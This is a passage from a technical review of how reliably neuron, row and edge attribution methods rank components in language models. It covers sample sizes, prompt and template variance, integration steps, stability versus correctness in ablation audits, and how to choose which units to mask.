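For the 250,880 neurons of the smaller DeepSeek model and an error of 0.1, r is about 806. Each order takes 250,880 passes, so the total is about 200 million. Guaranteeing this error for all neurons together takes only about four times as many orders as the 184 needed for a single neuron. Reducing the error adds far more passes, because the number of passes grows with 1/ε². An error of 0.001 would take two trillion. An error of 0.1 is of little use here, because if removing every neuron lowers the target by 1, the values sum to 1 and the average neuron's value is 0.000004.

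Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread in the contributions. Bernstein's inequality uses their variance, which is small because most neurons contribute almost nothing in most orders. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the desired error is 0.01, Hoeffding's bound requires about 81,000 orders and Bernstein's requires about 1,100, which still take 280 million passes.

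The larger saving comes from using each pass for every neuron. Each pass in a random order provides evidence about only the neuron just removed, whereas a random mask provides evidence about every neuron. If joint effects lie between 0 and 1 and masks switch off half of the neurons, the same kind of bound gives

m ≥ 2 · ln(2n/0.05) / ε²,

or about 3,200 passes for an error of 0.1 on all 250,880 neurons. This estimates D(i) at p = 0.5. Repeating it over a grid of values of p and averaging the results would approximate the Shapley value, probably for about twice as many passes. The budget of 200 million therefore reflects the choice of estimator more than the difficulty of the quantity. Both estimators still rely on heavily ablated models.

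### Noise draws

Some methods randomise the input instead of the components. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model's ability to use language. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and averaged how much each unit's activation changed. They then masked units one after another, starting with the most sensitive, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model that guesses evenly among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20.

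Qin and colleagues found that the number of units they had to mask in Llama-3.3-70B fluctuated with few draws and settled at seven with more than 80. The error of an average over K draws shrinks as 1/√K, so going from 80 draws to 100 reduces it by only about 11 percent. The result probably stabilises because these units react much more strongly than the rest, which leaves wide gaps in the ranking. It does not show that 100 draws would reliably rank ordinary neurons, whose scores lie close together. The published curve also covers only one model and tracks only how many units the search masks, so the units themselves could change while their number stayed the same. However, Qin and colleagues report finding the same units for any text longer than ten tokens.

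The units are mostly outputs of the MLP's last matrix, apparently coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They are not the hidden units that researchers usually call neurons. Masking the 1,000 most sensitive units of an earlier MLP matrix raised a small Qwen model's perplexity only from 18 to 43.

Qin and colleagues also masked every subset of the four units they found in two small Llama models. The table shows the highest perplexity for each number of masked units.

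| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The collapse happens only when all four are off, so single ablations would miss these units, and random masks at p = 0.03 would switch off all four only about once in 1.2 million passes. The noise draws found them because they measure sensitivity to the input, which happens to be high for these units. Cumulative masking then revealed their joint effect. Because the search stops at the first collapse, its count includes any harmless units ranked above the last essential one. The count was 45 in Qwen2.5-32B and 3 in Qwen2.5-72B, and some of the 45 may be harmless.

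### Prompts for ranking neurons

A neuron's effect varies from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation is c times its mean, the average over N prompts has a relative standard error of c/√N. If c is 1, getting the error down to 10 percent takes 100 prompts. Ranking two neurons with similar effects takes many more. If their true means differ by 5 percent and their effects vary independently, with c still 1, separating them by three standard errors takes 7,200 prompts. Rankings therefore stabilize with fewer prompts at the top, where effects differ widely, than around a cut-off that falls among similar neurons.

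*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on actual MLP neurons. At every token, it multiplies each neuron's output vector by the neuron's activation and measures how much of the result points in the same direction as the whole MLP's output. It then averages over tokens and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Computing the score requires only forward passes, but the score measures a neuron's share of its own layer's output, not its effect on the model's predictions.

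They scored the neurons of Qwen3-4B on 378 short Python programming problems, repeated the scoring with fewer problems, and compared the neurons selected in each layer. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Problems scored | Overlap with full set, top 1% | Overlap with full set, top 10% | Equivalent size of two independent sets |
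|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 21 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 272 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 849 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 2,908 |

The top 1 percent of a layer is about 97 neurons. An overlap of 0.58 means the two sets share roughly 71 neurons, and 0.82 means they share about 87. Ten problems are therefore enough to find most of the leading neurons under this score.

The comparison makes the ranking look more stable than it is, because the full set contains every smaller one. If scores for single problems have variance σ², the difference between the average over N problems and the average over all 378 has variance σ²(1/N − 1/378). The difference between the averages of two independent sets of M problems has variance 2σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the last column. Two independent sets would need about 270 problems each to agree at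 0.82, and two sets of 100 would probably agree at about 0.7. Wang and colleagues also drew the smaller sets with a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary across seeds.

A large number of tokens does not make up for a small number of prompts. The 378 answers contain 98,560 tokens, about 261 each, and the method's uncertainty margin treats all of them as independent. But tokens in the same answer share a topic and a style, so their scores may be correlated. If that correlation were only 0.05, the tokens would carry as much information as about 7,000 independent ones, and the true uncertainty would be nearly four times the calculated one.

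Wang and colleagues found that using more tokens helps. Zeroing the neurons they selected using all generated tokens cut accuracy on the programming problems from 82.3 to 3.2 percent, while zeroing those selected using only the first token of each answer cut it to 70.4 percent. They attribute the difference to the number of observations, but it could equally come from the token's position, since the first token of an answer to a programming problem carries little information about programming.

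### Prompts for ranking edges

Researchers have examined sampling error more thoroughly for edges than for neurons. Studies of edges usually select a circuit, a small set of edges that a method identifies as responsible for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for many edges. Gradient estimates of the same effects often had a standard deviation larger than the mean. At these ratios, a gradient method needs at least four times as many prompts as exact ablation to reach the same relative error, though it may still take far less compute.

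They then tested whole circuits, which they found with integrated gradients in most of their experiments. They resampled the original prompts with the bootstrap in one test, generated new datasets in another, and paraphrased the prompts in a third. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
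| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John and Mary, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John and Mary, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Just one of these eight cases meets this minimum.

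The bootstrap column is hard to compare with the others. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, yet the circuits found from them overlap much less in every case but the last. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse. On the task with John and Mary in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the runs probably also differed in the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. Size matters because some circuits in this study had fewer than ten edges, and replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75.

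A better scoring method can reduce the number of prompts needed. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Across sets, circuits selected by conductance overlapped at least as much as those selected by integrated gradients, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. Wu and colleagues analysed each sentence template separately to keep the effect of prompt choice separate from that of wording. Four sets give only six pairs, which is enough to compare the two methods over many templates but too few to measure either method's stability precisely.

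### Why more prompts do not fix the wording

The circuit also depends on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. One plausible reason is that the subject comes right before the verb in some templates, while in others the model has to keep track of the subject's number across another noun.

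When effects are averaged over prompts from both templates, the ranking of components depends on the share of prompts from each. Suppose component u has an effect of 1 in the first template and 0 in the second, v has an effect of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and w has an effect of 0.45 in both. With equal numbers of prompts from each template, u and v average 0.5 and rank above w. With 60 percent of the prompts from the first template, v falls to 0.4 and ranks below w. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would make the researcher more certain of the ranking, but the ranking would still depend on those proportions.

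For a behaviour with many possible wordings, the templates are themselves a sample. With N prompts spread evenly over K randomly chosen templates, the average effect has a variance of about

σ_w²/N + σ_b²/K,

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the effect within a template and σ_b that of the average effect between templates. Let both be 0.5. Ten templates with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 0.16, and raising this to 10,000 prompts each still gives 0.16. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 40 templates lowers it to 0.08.

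The paraphrasing results in the table, where overlap stayed between 0.64 and 0.89, may not contradict this. A paraphrase can leave the structure of a sentence unchanged, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, on which Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups. How much wording matters seems to depend on what changes. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to try to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but it pushed the model towards singular verbs. This result is stronger evidence than a low overlap that a circuit found on one sentence may not work on another.

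Low overlap between circuits can be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying an earlier sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and ran each extraction three times. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency, but circuits found on one kind of token generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect the difference when the researchers trained small models to use two different rules.

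Running each circuit on the other condition's prompts therefore shows whether an unstable selection matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping only the edges that most repeated runs select. With 11 independent runs, an edge that each run selects with probability 0.7 has a 92 percent chance of winning the majority vote, and an edge with probability 0.3 has an 8 percent chance. For edges near 0.5, the result is still a matter of chance. Voting also doesn't remove the effect of settings that every run shares. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of the integrated-gradients method, the replacement values and the way scores are combined, and obtained a circuit whose overlap with the original was only 0.09.

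### Integration steps

Repeating integrated gradients with the same steps gives the same scores, including any error in them. The size of that error depends on how the slope changes along the path and where the method measures it.

In the earlier log-probability example, restoring the neuron moves the gap from −2 to 6, and the true effect is 2.12. A common rule divides the path into equal steps and measures the slope at the start of each. Measuring the slope at the middle of each step takes the same compute.

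| Steps | Slope at the start of each step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.85 | +34% |
| 20 | 2.30 | +8% |
| 200 | 2.14 | +0.8% |

Measuring the slope at the middle of each step gives 2.11 with five steps, an error of half a percent. For a smooth curve like this one, the point within each step where the slope is measured matters more than the number of steps. Wu and colleagues, who measure slopes at the start of each step, used 200 steps for the GPT-2 and Pythia models and 150 for a set of models with sparse weights.

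Abrupt changes need many steps under either rule. Suppose a head switches its attention within 1 percent of the path, and the target rises by 1 during that interval and nowhere else. With 20 evenly spaced points, the chance that one of them falls in the interval is one in five. The score is 5 if one does and 0 otherwise. With 200 points, two fall in the interval and the score is 1, which is correct. A researcher can detect such failures without knowing the shape of the curve by checking whether the scores sum to the total change in the target. If the sum is off by 10 percent, some scores are wrong. A correct sum is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

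Steps and prompts share the same compute budget. Running 200 steps on 1,000 prompts takes as much compute as 600,000 forward passes, more than ablating every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B once on a single prompt. For the log-probability curve above and a neuron whose effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the best way to split 10,000 forward-and-backward passes is about 60 steps on 170 prompts if slopes are measured at the start of each step. The typical error is then 5 percent. Measuring slopes in the middle of each step reduces the number of steps needed to 5, so the same budget covers 2,000 prompts and the error falls to about 1 percent.

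| Count | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks | Chance differences in which other neurons are off | Interactions at the chosen p | Derivation under additivity: about 540 passes for ten large effects among 10,000 neurons, 42,000 for an effect a tenth as large |
| Random orders | Chance differences in the order of removal | Damage to the model when most neurons are off | Hoeffding's bound: 806 orders, or 200 million passes, for an error of 0.1 on 250,880 neurons |
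| Noise draws | Chance differences in the noise | Any gap between sensitivity and effect | Qin and colleagues: count stable above 80 draws, for MLP outputs in one model |
| Prompts | Variation between prompts with the same wording | Differences between wordings | Wang and colleagues: overlap of 0.82 at 100 problems, for neurons; Méloux and colleagues: 0.33 to 1.00 under the bootstrap, for edges |
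| Templates | Variation between wordings | Bias from wordings the sample omits | Wu and colleagues: almost no overlap between two groups of templates, for edges |
| Integration steps | Error in the average slope | Variation between prompts | Worked example: 34 percent error at 5 steps and 0.8 percent at 200, or 0.5 percent at 5 steps with midpoints |

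## Whether a stable ranking is a correct one

With enough masks, prompts and integration steps, a researcher can usually get the same ranking twice. The ranking may still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Researchers often test stability instead of correctness because it requires only a second set of scores, whereas testing correctness requires real ablations.

### The case for checking stability

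If two runs rank the same neurons in different orders, at least one of them is wrong. Low stability also limits how accurate the scores can be. If each run's scores consist of a repeatable part plus independent noise, and the scores from two runs have a correlation of r, then one run's scores can have a correlation of at most √r with the true effects. Mishra's split-half correlation of 0.06 for single neurons would put this limit at about 0.24, so a researcher could reject that ranking without further tests. High stability doesn't show that a ranking is correct, because √r is only an upper limit. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.99, their correlation with the true effects could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.995.

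Stability can also show how far down a ranking the order is reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, find this point from the spread of repeated scores. They developed the method for input features and present it as a complement to other checks. It could suit neurons too, because their scores tend to be far apart at the top of a ranking and close together further down.

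Sometimes no single order is correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if some input features carry nearly the same information, a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it gives every pair a definite order. Equally good models may rely on either of two such features, so a ranking that matches each model will vary between models, and one that always puts the same feature first will be wrong for about half of them. The only stable and faithful choice is to report a tie. The theorem concerns different models, not repeated scoring of one model, but two backup neurons cause a similar problem because a learned mask may keep either of them.

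### Variance and bias

Variance is the part of a score's error that changes from run to run, and bias is the part that stays the same. For a score averaged over N independent samples,

expected squared error = (long-run average score − true effect)² + σ²/N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score for one sample. More samples shrink only the second term. The first contains errors such as the difference between a slope and an ablation.

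More samples can make a wrong order more stable. Suppose neuron A has a true effect of 0.10, but the method estimates it as 0.02 on average. Neuron B has a true effect of 0.05, which the method estimates correctly on average. Let σ be 0.05 for both. With 8 samples, the method ranks B above A about 88 percent of the time, and two independent runs give the same order about 80 percent of the time. With 128 samples, both runs almost always give the same wrong order.

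Scores that ignore the data give perfectly stable rankings, whether or not those rankings are correct. For example, ranking neurons by the size of their weights gives the same order for every set of prompts.

### An audit of seven rankings

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared stability with the results of real ablations. They ablated individual rows of the attention and MLP weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output. In Llama's MLP, a neuron multiplies the outputs of two rows, so zeroing either one turns the neuron off. Rows of this kind make up two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest produce numbers in the queries, keys and values, or in the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream.

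Seven methods, which Eswar and colleagues call selectors, ranked the rows:

- **Random:** arbitrary scores.
- **Magnitude:** the average size of the row's weights.
- **Wanda:** the size of each weight times the typical size of its input, added up over the row.
- **Mean activation:** the average size of the row's output.
- **LRP:** layer-wise relevance propagation.
- **Integrated gradients:** 16 steps from a reference state of zero.
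- **Consensus:** the average of a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

Eswar and colleagues used up to 128 short Wikipedia passages to compute the scores that need data. They then zeroed the 30 percent of rows with the lowest scores and measured the model's perplexity on other passages. They did the same for the 30 percent with the highest scores. A good ranking should give low perplexity in the first test and high perplexity in the second. They define the validity gap as the second perplexity minus the first.

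The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The last column is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two perplexities, calculated here from the published figures.

| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
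| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Magnitude | (uses no data) | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking with 8 samples as with 128, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest made Llama slightly worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of 128,256. The result for Qwen3-8B was similar. Mean activation had a higher rank correlation than integrated gradients (0.995 versus 0.982), but removing its lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of about 66,000, versus 229 for integrated gradients.

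A row with a small output can still be essential if later layers multiply that output by large weights. Mean activation ignores those layers, and more data cannot correct this. On Llama-3.1-8B, going from 8 to 128 samples lowered the perplexity from 123 to 98 for integrated gradients and from 1,092 to 830 for LRP. For mean activation, it varied between 86,000 and 284,000 without a clear trend. It is safer to conclude that Wanda was badly wrong at every sample size than to say, as Eswar and colleagues do, that more data made it worse. Its perplexity rose from 197,000 to 360,000, but both figures are worse than uniform guessing, and with 50 percent of the rows zeroed, more data lowered it from 263,000 to 89,000.

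In the audit, integrated gradients were more stable than LRP and better at finding dispensable rows, and both methods improved as more samples made their rankings more stable. Stability can therefore help a researcher decide how many samples a method needs, but it is a poor way to choose between methods.

Mean activation failed mainly at the bottom of its ranking. Zeroing the top-ranked 5 percent of rows raised perplexity to 715,000, about as high as for LRP and integrated gradients. Someone looking only for important rows might therefore miss the problem. However, 5 percent is nearly 69,000 rows, and the test doesn't measure whether they are in the right order.

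### What the validity gap rewards

The validity gap depends almost entirely on the perplexity after zeroing the highest-ranked rows, because it is so much larger than the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap makes LRP look about six times as good as integrated gradients, even though zeroing LRP's lowest-ranked rows did far more damage. On Llama-3.2-1B, the gap is 1.67 million for mean activation and 0.82 million for integrated gradients, but the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows was about 94,000 for mean activation and 603 for integrated gradients. The difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities gives more sensible values: 2.9 for mean activation and 7.2 for integrated gradients.

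*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same problem for input features. Two measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so which explanation seems more faithful depends partly on the measure used.

A low perplexity in this comparison also doesn't mean the model still works well. The intact Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67 percent on eight standard tasks. With 30 percent of its rows zeroed, it averaged 38 percent for rows selected by integrated gradients, 29 percent for rows selected by LRP and 32 percent for random rows. With 10 percent zeroed, the averages were 58, 33 and 31 percent, in the same order. At 10 percent, only integrated gradients and the consensus ranking preserved most of the model's ability.

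### Choosing layers and choosing rows

A ranking can do well because it picks the right layers, even if its choice of rows within them is no better than chance. A layer-matched control tests for this by zeroing as many rows in each layer as the real mask does, but choosing them at random.

| Rows zeroed (30%) | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
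| Random, LRP's layer counts | 459 | 649 |
| Chosen by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, integrated gradients' layer counts | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |

In both models, removing random rows did less damage than removing the rows LRP chose from the same layers. LRP's advantage over mean activation in this test therefore comes from how it distributes the removed rows among layers. Integrated gradients chose rows much better than random selection did. In Llama, about 70 percent of their improvement over random rows, measured by log perplexity, came from how they distributed the rows among layers and 30 percent from which rows they chose. A correct allocation to layers is useful for pruning, but a researcher could not use it to identify which neurons to study.

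Combining LRP with integrated gradients gave the lowest perplexity in four of the five models, and nearly the lowest in the fifth, Gemma-3-12B. Comparing methods can reveal a bias that repeated runs of one method would miss, but only if the methods make different mistakes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Wanda and mean activation rankings had a rank correlation of 0.88, even though both were wrong. Some of the benefit for LRP did not come from agreement between methods, since averaging its ranks with randomly shuffled ranks from integrated gradients lowered the perplexity from 830 to 119.

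### Making a model refuse

Rows that matter for predicting text in general may not be the ones behind a particular behaviour, so Eswar and colleagues also tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Their target compares the logits of words that usually open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". LRP or integrated gradients estimate how strongly each row pushes towards compliance, both on harmful requests and on similar harmless ones. The score of a row is

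(rank on harmful requests) − (rank on harmless requests) − λ · (rank for general text),

where each rank is a percentile within the row's layer, from 0 to 1.

With λ = 0.5, a row ranked 0.95 on harmful requests, 0.30 on harmless requests and 0.20 on general text scores 0.55. A row that promotes compliance with every request and also matters for general text, with ranks of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, scores −0.45. Subtracting the rank on harmless requests makes the score specific to harmful ones, and subtracting half the rank on general text protects rows that the model needs for writing. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

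In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing rows by LRP raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate from 49 percent to 82 percent, and choosing them by integrated gradients raised it to 84 percent. The model refused at most 2 percent of the matched harmless requests. Choosing rows by mean activation lowered the rate for hate-related requests to 12 percent, so its stable ranking did not help here either. These figures are the best of up to 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows, though neighbouring settings gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of these.

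Layer-matched controls gave much lower refusal rates. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused after zeroing LRP's rows, and the average after zeroing each of three random sets with as many rows in each layer as LRP's.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed (%) | LRP's rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81 | 27 |
| Crime | 2 | 93 | 26 |
| Adult content | 1 | 50 | 4 |
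| Medical | 10 | 77 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 10 | 56 | 0.5 |

For hate and crime, this is good evidence that the choice of rows matters, not only the choice of layers. But the random sets lowered refusals of hateful requests below the original 49 percent, so the gain over the unedited model is smaller than the gain over the random sets.

The medical and legal results are harder to interpret. LRP's selection excludes rows that matter for general text, but the random selection can include them. Zeroing 10 percent of rows at random raised perplexity above 20,000 in the earlier test, and a model in that state can't write a refusal. The random control might therefore fail because it breaks the model. A better control would use random rows that are as important for general text as LRP's rows.

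### Many sets that work

LRP and integrated gradients both made the models refuse, but they picked mostly different rows. For the top 1 percent of rows, the Jaccard overlap was between 0.03 and 0.06 in all four models, so the two sets shared about 6 to 11 percent of their rows. The overlap in neurons could be higher because each neuron has two rows. If each method picks a different one, both turn off the same neuron, but the row overlap doesn't count this as a match.

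Eswar and colleagues attribute the low overlap to redundancy, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce refusal. But backup neurons have to be removed together to have an effect, whereas here removing either set is enough to stop the model from complying. That would happen if compliance needed both sets, or if many small contributions together had to exceed a threshold.

Suppose ten rows each add 1 to the model's tendency to comply, and the model refuses when the total is 6 or less. Zeroing any four rows makes it refuse, so 210 sets work equally well, and some pairs of sets share no rows. A method that reports one of these sets has found one of many ways to change the behaviour, so it would be a mistake to call that set "the mechanism". The experiment also removes rows that promote compliance, so it doesn't identify what made the unedited model refuse about half of the hateful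 requests.

A claim to have found the mechanism needs evidence that the rows are necessary, which the audit by design does not test. One test would be to repeat the search without allowing changes to the rows already found. If the search finds another set that works, the original rows are not the only way to produce the effect. Similarly, in Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, two sets of neurons with no members in common could often change the same answer.

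### Useful edits from unstable rankings

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied why Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck when writing long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, for example, the smallest model (E2B) correctly listed most of the first 47, then repeated "Volans" until the end. The researchers scored MLP neurons by activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log probability, then tried editing the highest-scoring neurons.

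The rankings were very unstable. Across recordings of loops on the same prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.056 for the E4B model and 0.122 for the 31-billion-parameter model. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer chosen for editing. Yet zeroing three neurons in E4B reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new runs. Each of five random sets of three neurons from the same layer left 4 to 10 loops per group of 48 runs when zeroed, while the chosen set left 2 in one group and none in the other.

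These results are compatible because the correlation covers every neuron in the layer, and most of them probably have little to do with the loop. In E4B, the top 100 neurons had an average overlap of 0.097, at least ten times what chance would produce in a layer of 10,240 neurons, so the top of the ranking was partly repeatable. The variation may also be real, since a gradient score for one recording has no sampling noise and different loops may depend on different neurons.

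Stability across prompts could be the wrong criterion for choosing which neurons to edit. In the 31B model, zeroing the neurons that ranked high on both of two prompts reduced the number of loops in 64 runs from 13 to between 9 and 11. Zeroing the neurons that ranked high on either prompt removed all the loops. But that combined set had 1,062 neurons, while the shared sets had at most 33, so the difference could come from the number of neurons zeroed.

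The success of these edits is also weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because Lazaridis and colleagues used the ranking only to suggest candidates, then chose the final edits by generating complete answers and counting loops. All the loops in the later test came from four prompts that reworded earlier ones. When they allowed for variation between prompts, the 95 percent interval for E4B ran from an increase of 2 percentage points to a reduction of 49.

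The single-neuron edit in the paper's title, which reverses the sign of one neuron's output in E2B, removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose it. In 96 new runs, it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, preventing five of the original six but causing three new ones. A two-neuron version reduced the number to 1, but the lists became less complete, with coverage falling from 80 to 70 percent.

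### Whether deletion is a fair test

All of this evidence relies on ablations, so it raises the same doubt as random masks did. A large rise in perplexity might reflect the model's unusual state more than the importance of the missing rows. Eswar and colleagues respond that the validity gap compares two ablations of the same size, so any general effect of removing rows should cancel out.

Subtracting the first perplexity from the second would work if the shock added the same amount to both, but the first is usually so much smaller that subtracting it hardly changes the result. The random ranking shows how unequal the shocks can be. It has no important or unimportant end, so zeroing rows from either end should give similar perplexities, yet zeroing 5 percent of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B gave 5,647 and 101. A few essential rows can probably make this much difference. The layer-matched controls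 are better than subtraction because they keep the number of zeroed rows in each layer fixed, and they show that integrated gradients chose better rows than chance.

The refusal experiment gives the best answer, because a model that is merely broken would not refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. For hate and crime, perplexity stayed between 13 and 15 with the attribution methods, but accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 22 to 34 percentage points from 51 percent. The models also refused 66 to 88 percent of harmless questions that look harmful, up from about 30 percent. For medical and legal requests, LRP's edits reduced maths accuracy to zero, so the argument that the model kept its abilities does not apply to them.

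None of the controls tests the choice of zero as the replacement value. For input features, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on the replacement value. The audit may therefore favour integrated gradients, whose reference state was also zero. Mean ablation could do much less damage than zero ablation when a row's output is nearly constant. Repeating the audit with mean ablation would show how much of the large difference between mean activation and integrated gradients depends on replacing with zero.

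## Choosing what to mask from the scores

After ranking neurons, the researcher has to decide how many to ablate, from which end of the list, and what value to put in their place. Learned masks settle the first two questions during training, but other scores leave them open. The right choice depends on whether the goal is to suppress a behaviour, which requires ablating the neurons that drive it, or to make the model smaller or faster, which requires ablating neurons it can do without. A ranking by single effects can misidentify both the driving neurons at the top of the list and the dispensable ones at the bottom.

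### Why the top of the list can be the wrong set

Suppose the two backup neurons, a and b, share a model with two independent neurons, c and d, and the target is

a + b − ab + 0.1c + 0.1d.

All four activations are 1, so the target is 1.2. The single effects are 0 for a and b, and 0.1 for c and d. The table shows what happens when the researcher ablates two neurons.

| Neurons ablated | Target | Fall in the target |
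|---|---|---|
| c and d, the highest single effects | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| a and b, the lowest single effects | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| a and c | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The two top-scoring neurons, c and d, are the wrong pair to ablate for suppressing the behaviour, because ablating a and b has five times the effect. The bottom two, a and b, are therefore the worst pair to prune. The best pair to prune is one backup neuron (a or b) and one independent neuron (c or d). Integrated gradients give a and b 0.5 each and leave c and d at 0.1, so the top two are the right pair to ablate for suppression. Pruning the bottom two has an effect of 0.2, which is close to the minimum for any pair, 0.1.

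Rescoring after each removal solves the pruning problem. Once a is gone, the single effect of b rises from 0 to 1, so the next neuron to remove is c or d. Rescoring doesn't solve the suppression problem, because the researcher removes c and d first while a and b still score 0. It helps with suppression when two neurons are both necessary. If the target is ab + 0.5c, the single effects are 1, 1 and 0.5, so a researcher who removes the top two neurons from a fixed list ablates a and b, which leaves 0.5. With rescoring, b has no effect once a is gone, so the researcher removes c next and the target falls to 0.

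Rescoring after each removal would take several thousand rounds for a set of several thousand neurons. One compromise is to remove neurons in batches. Hwang and colleagues did this with cache entries and found that recalculating the scores gave a small improvement. Another is to work through the model layer by layer, rescoring the deeper layers each time. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues rejected this because the computation grows with the number of layers. They also found that switching off neurons in earlier layers changes the scores in later ones, and that the effect is much larger for MLP neurons than for attention heads.

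### Checking the candidates together

Ablating each candidate alone would discard both backup neurons. It is safer to ablate the whole candidate set, then restore one member at a time while the others stay off. If the set is a, b and c, restoring a or b raises the target by 1, and restoring c raises it by 0.1. The two checks also differed in a real model, on Shilov and colleagues' group of six neurons for words after "an". Ablating the strongest neuron alone changed almost nothing, but restoring it with the other five off reversed most of the effect of ablating all six.

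The researcher can drop a neuron from the set if restoring it makes no difference, but should drop only one at a time. If the target is ab, restoring either neuron alone changes nothing, but dropping both would undo the suppression. After the researcher drops a, restoring b brings the target back to 1, so b must stay ablated. The check takes one forward pass per candidate per prompt, the same as verifying candidates singly.

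### Signs, thresholds and layers

To suppress a behaviour, the researcher needs to ablate the neurons with the highest signed scores, because ablating neurons that oppose the behaviour strengthens that behaviour. The choice is less clear for pruning. Pruning by signed score removes the strongest opposing neurons first, even though the model uses them heavily, while pruning by absolute value starts with the neurons that have the least estimated effect in either direction.

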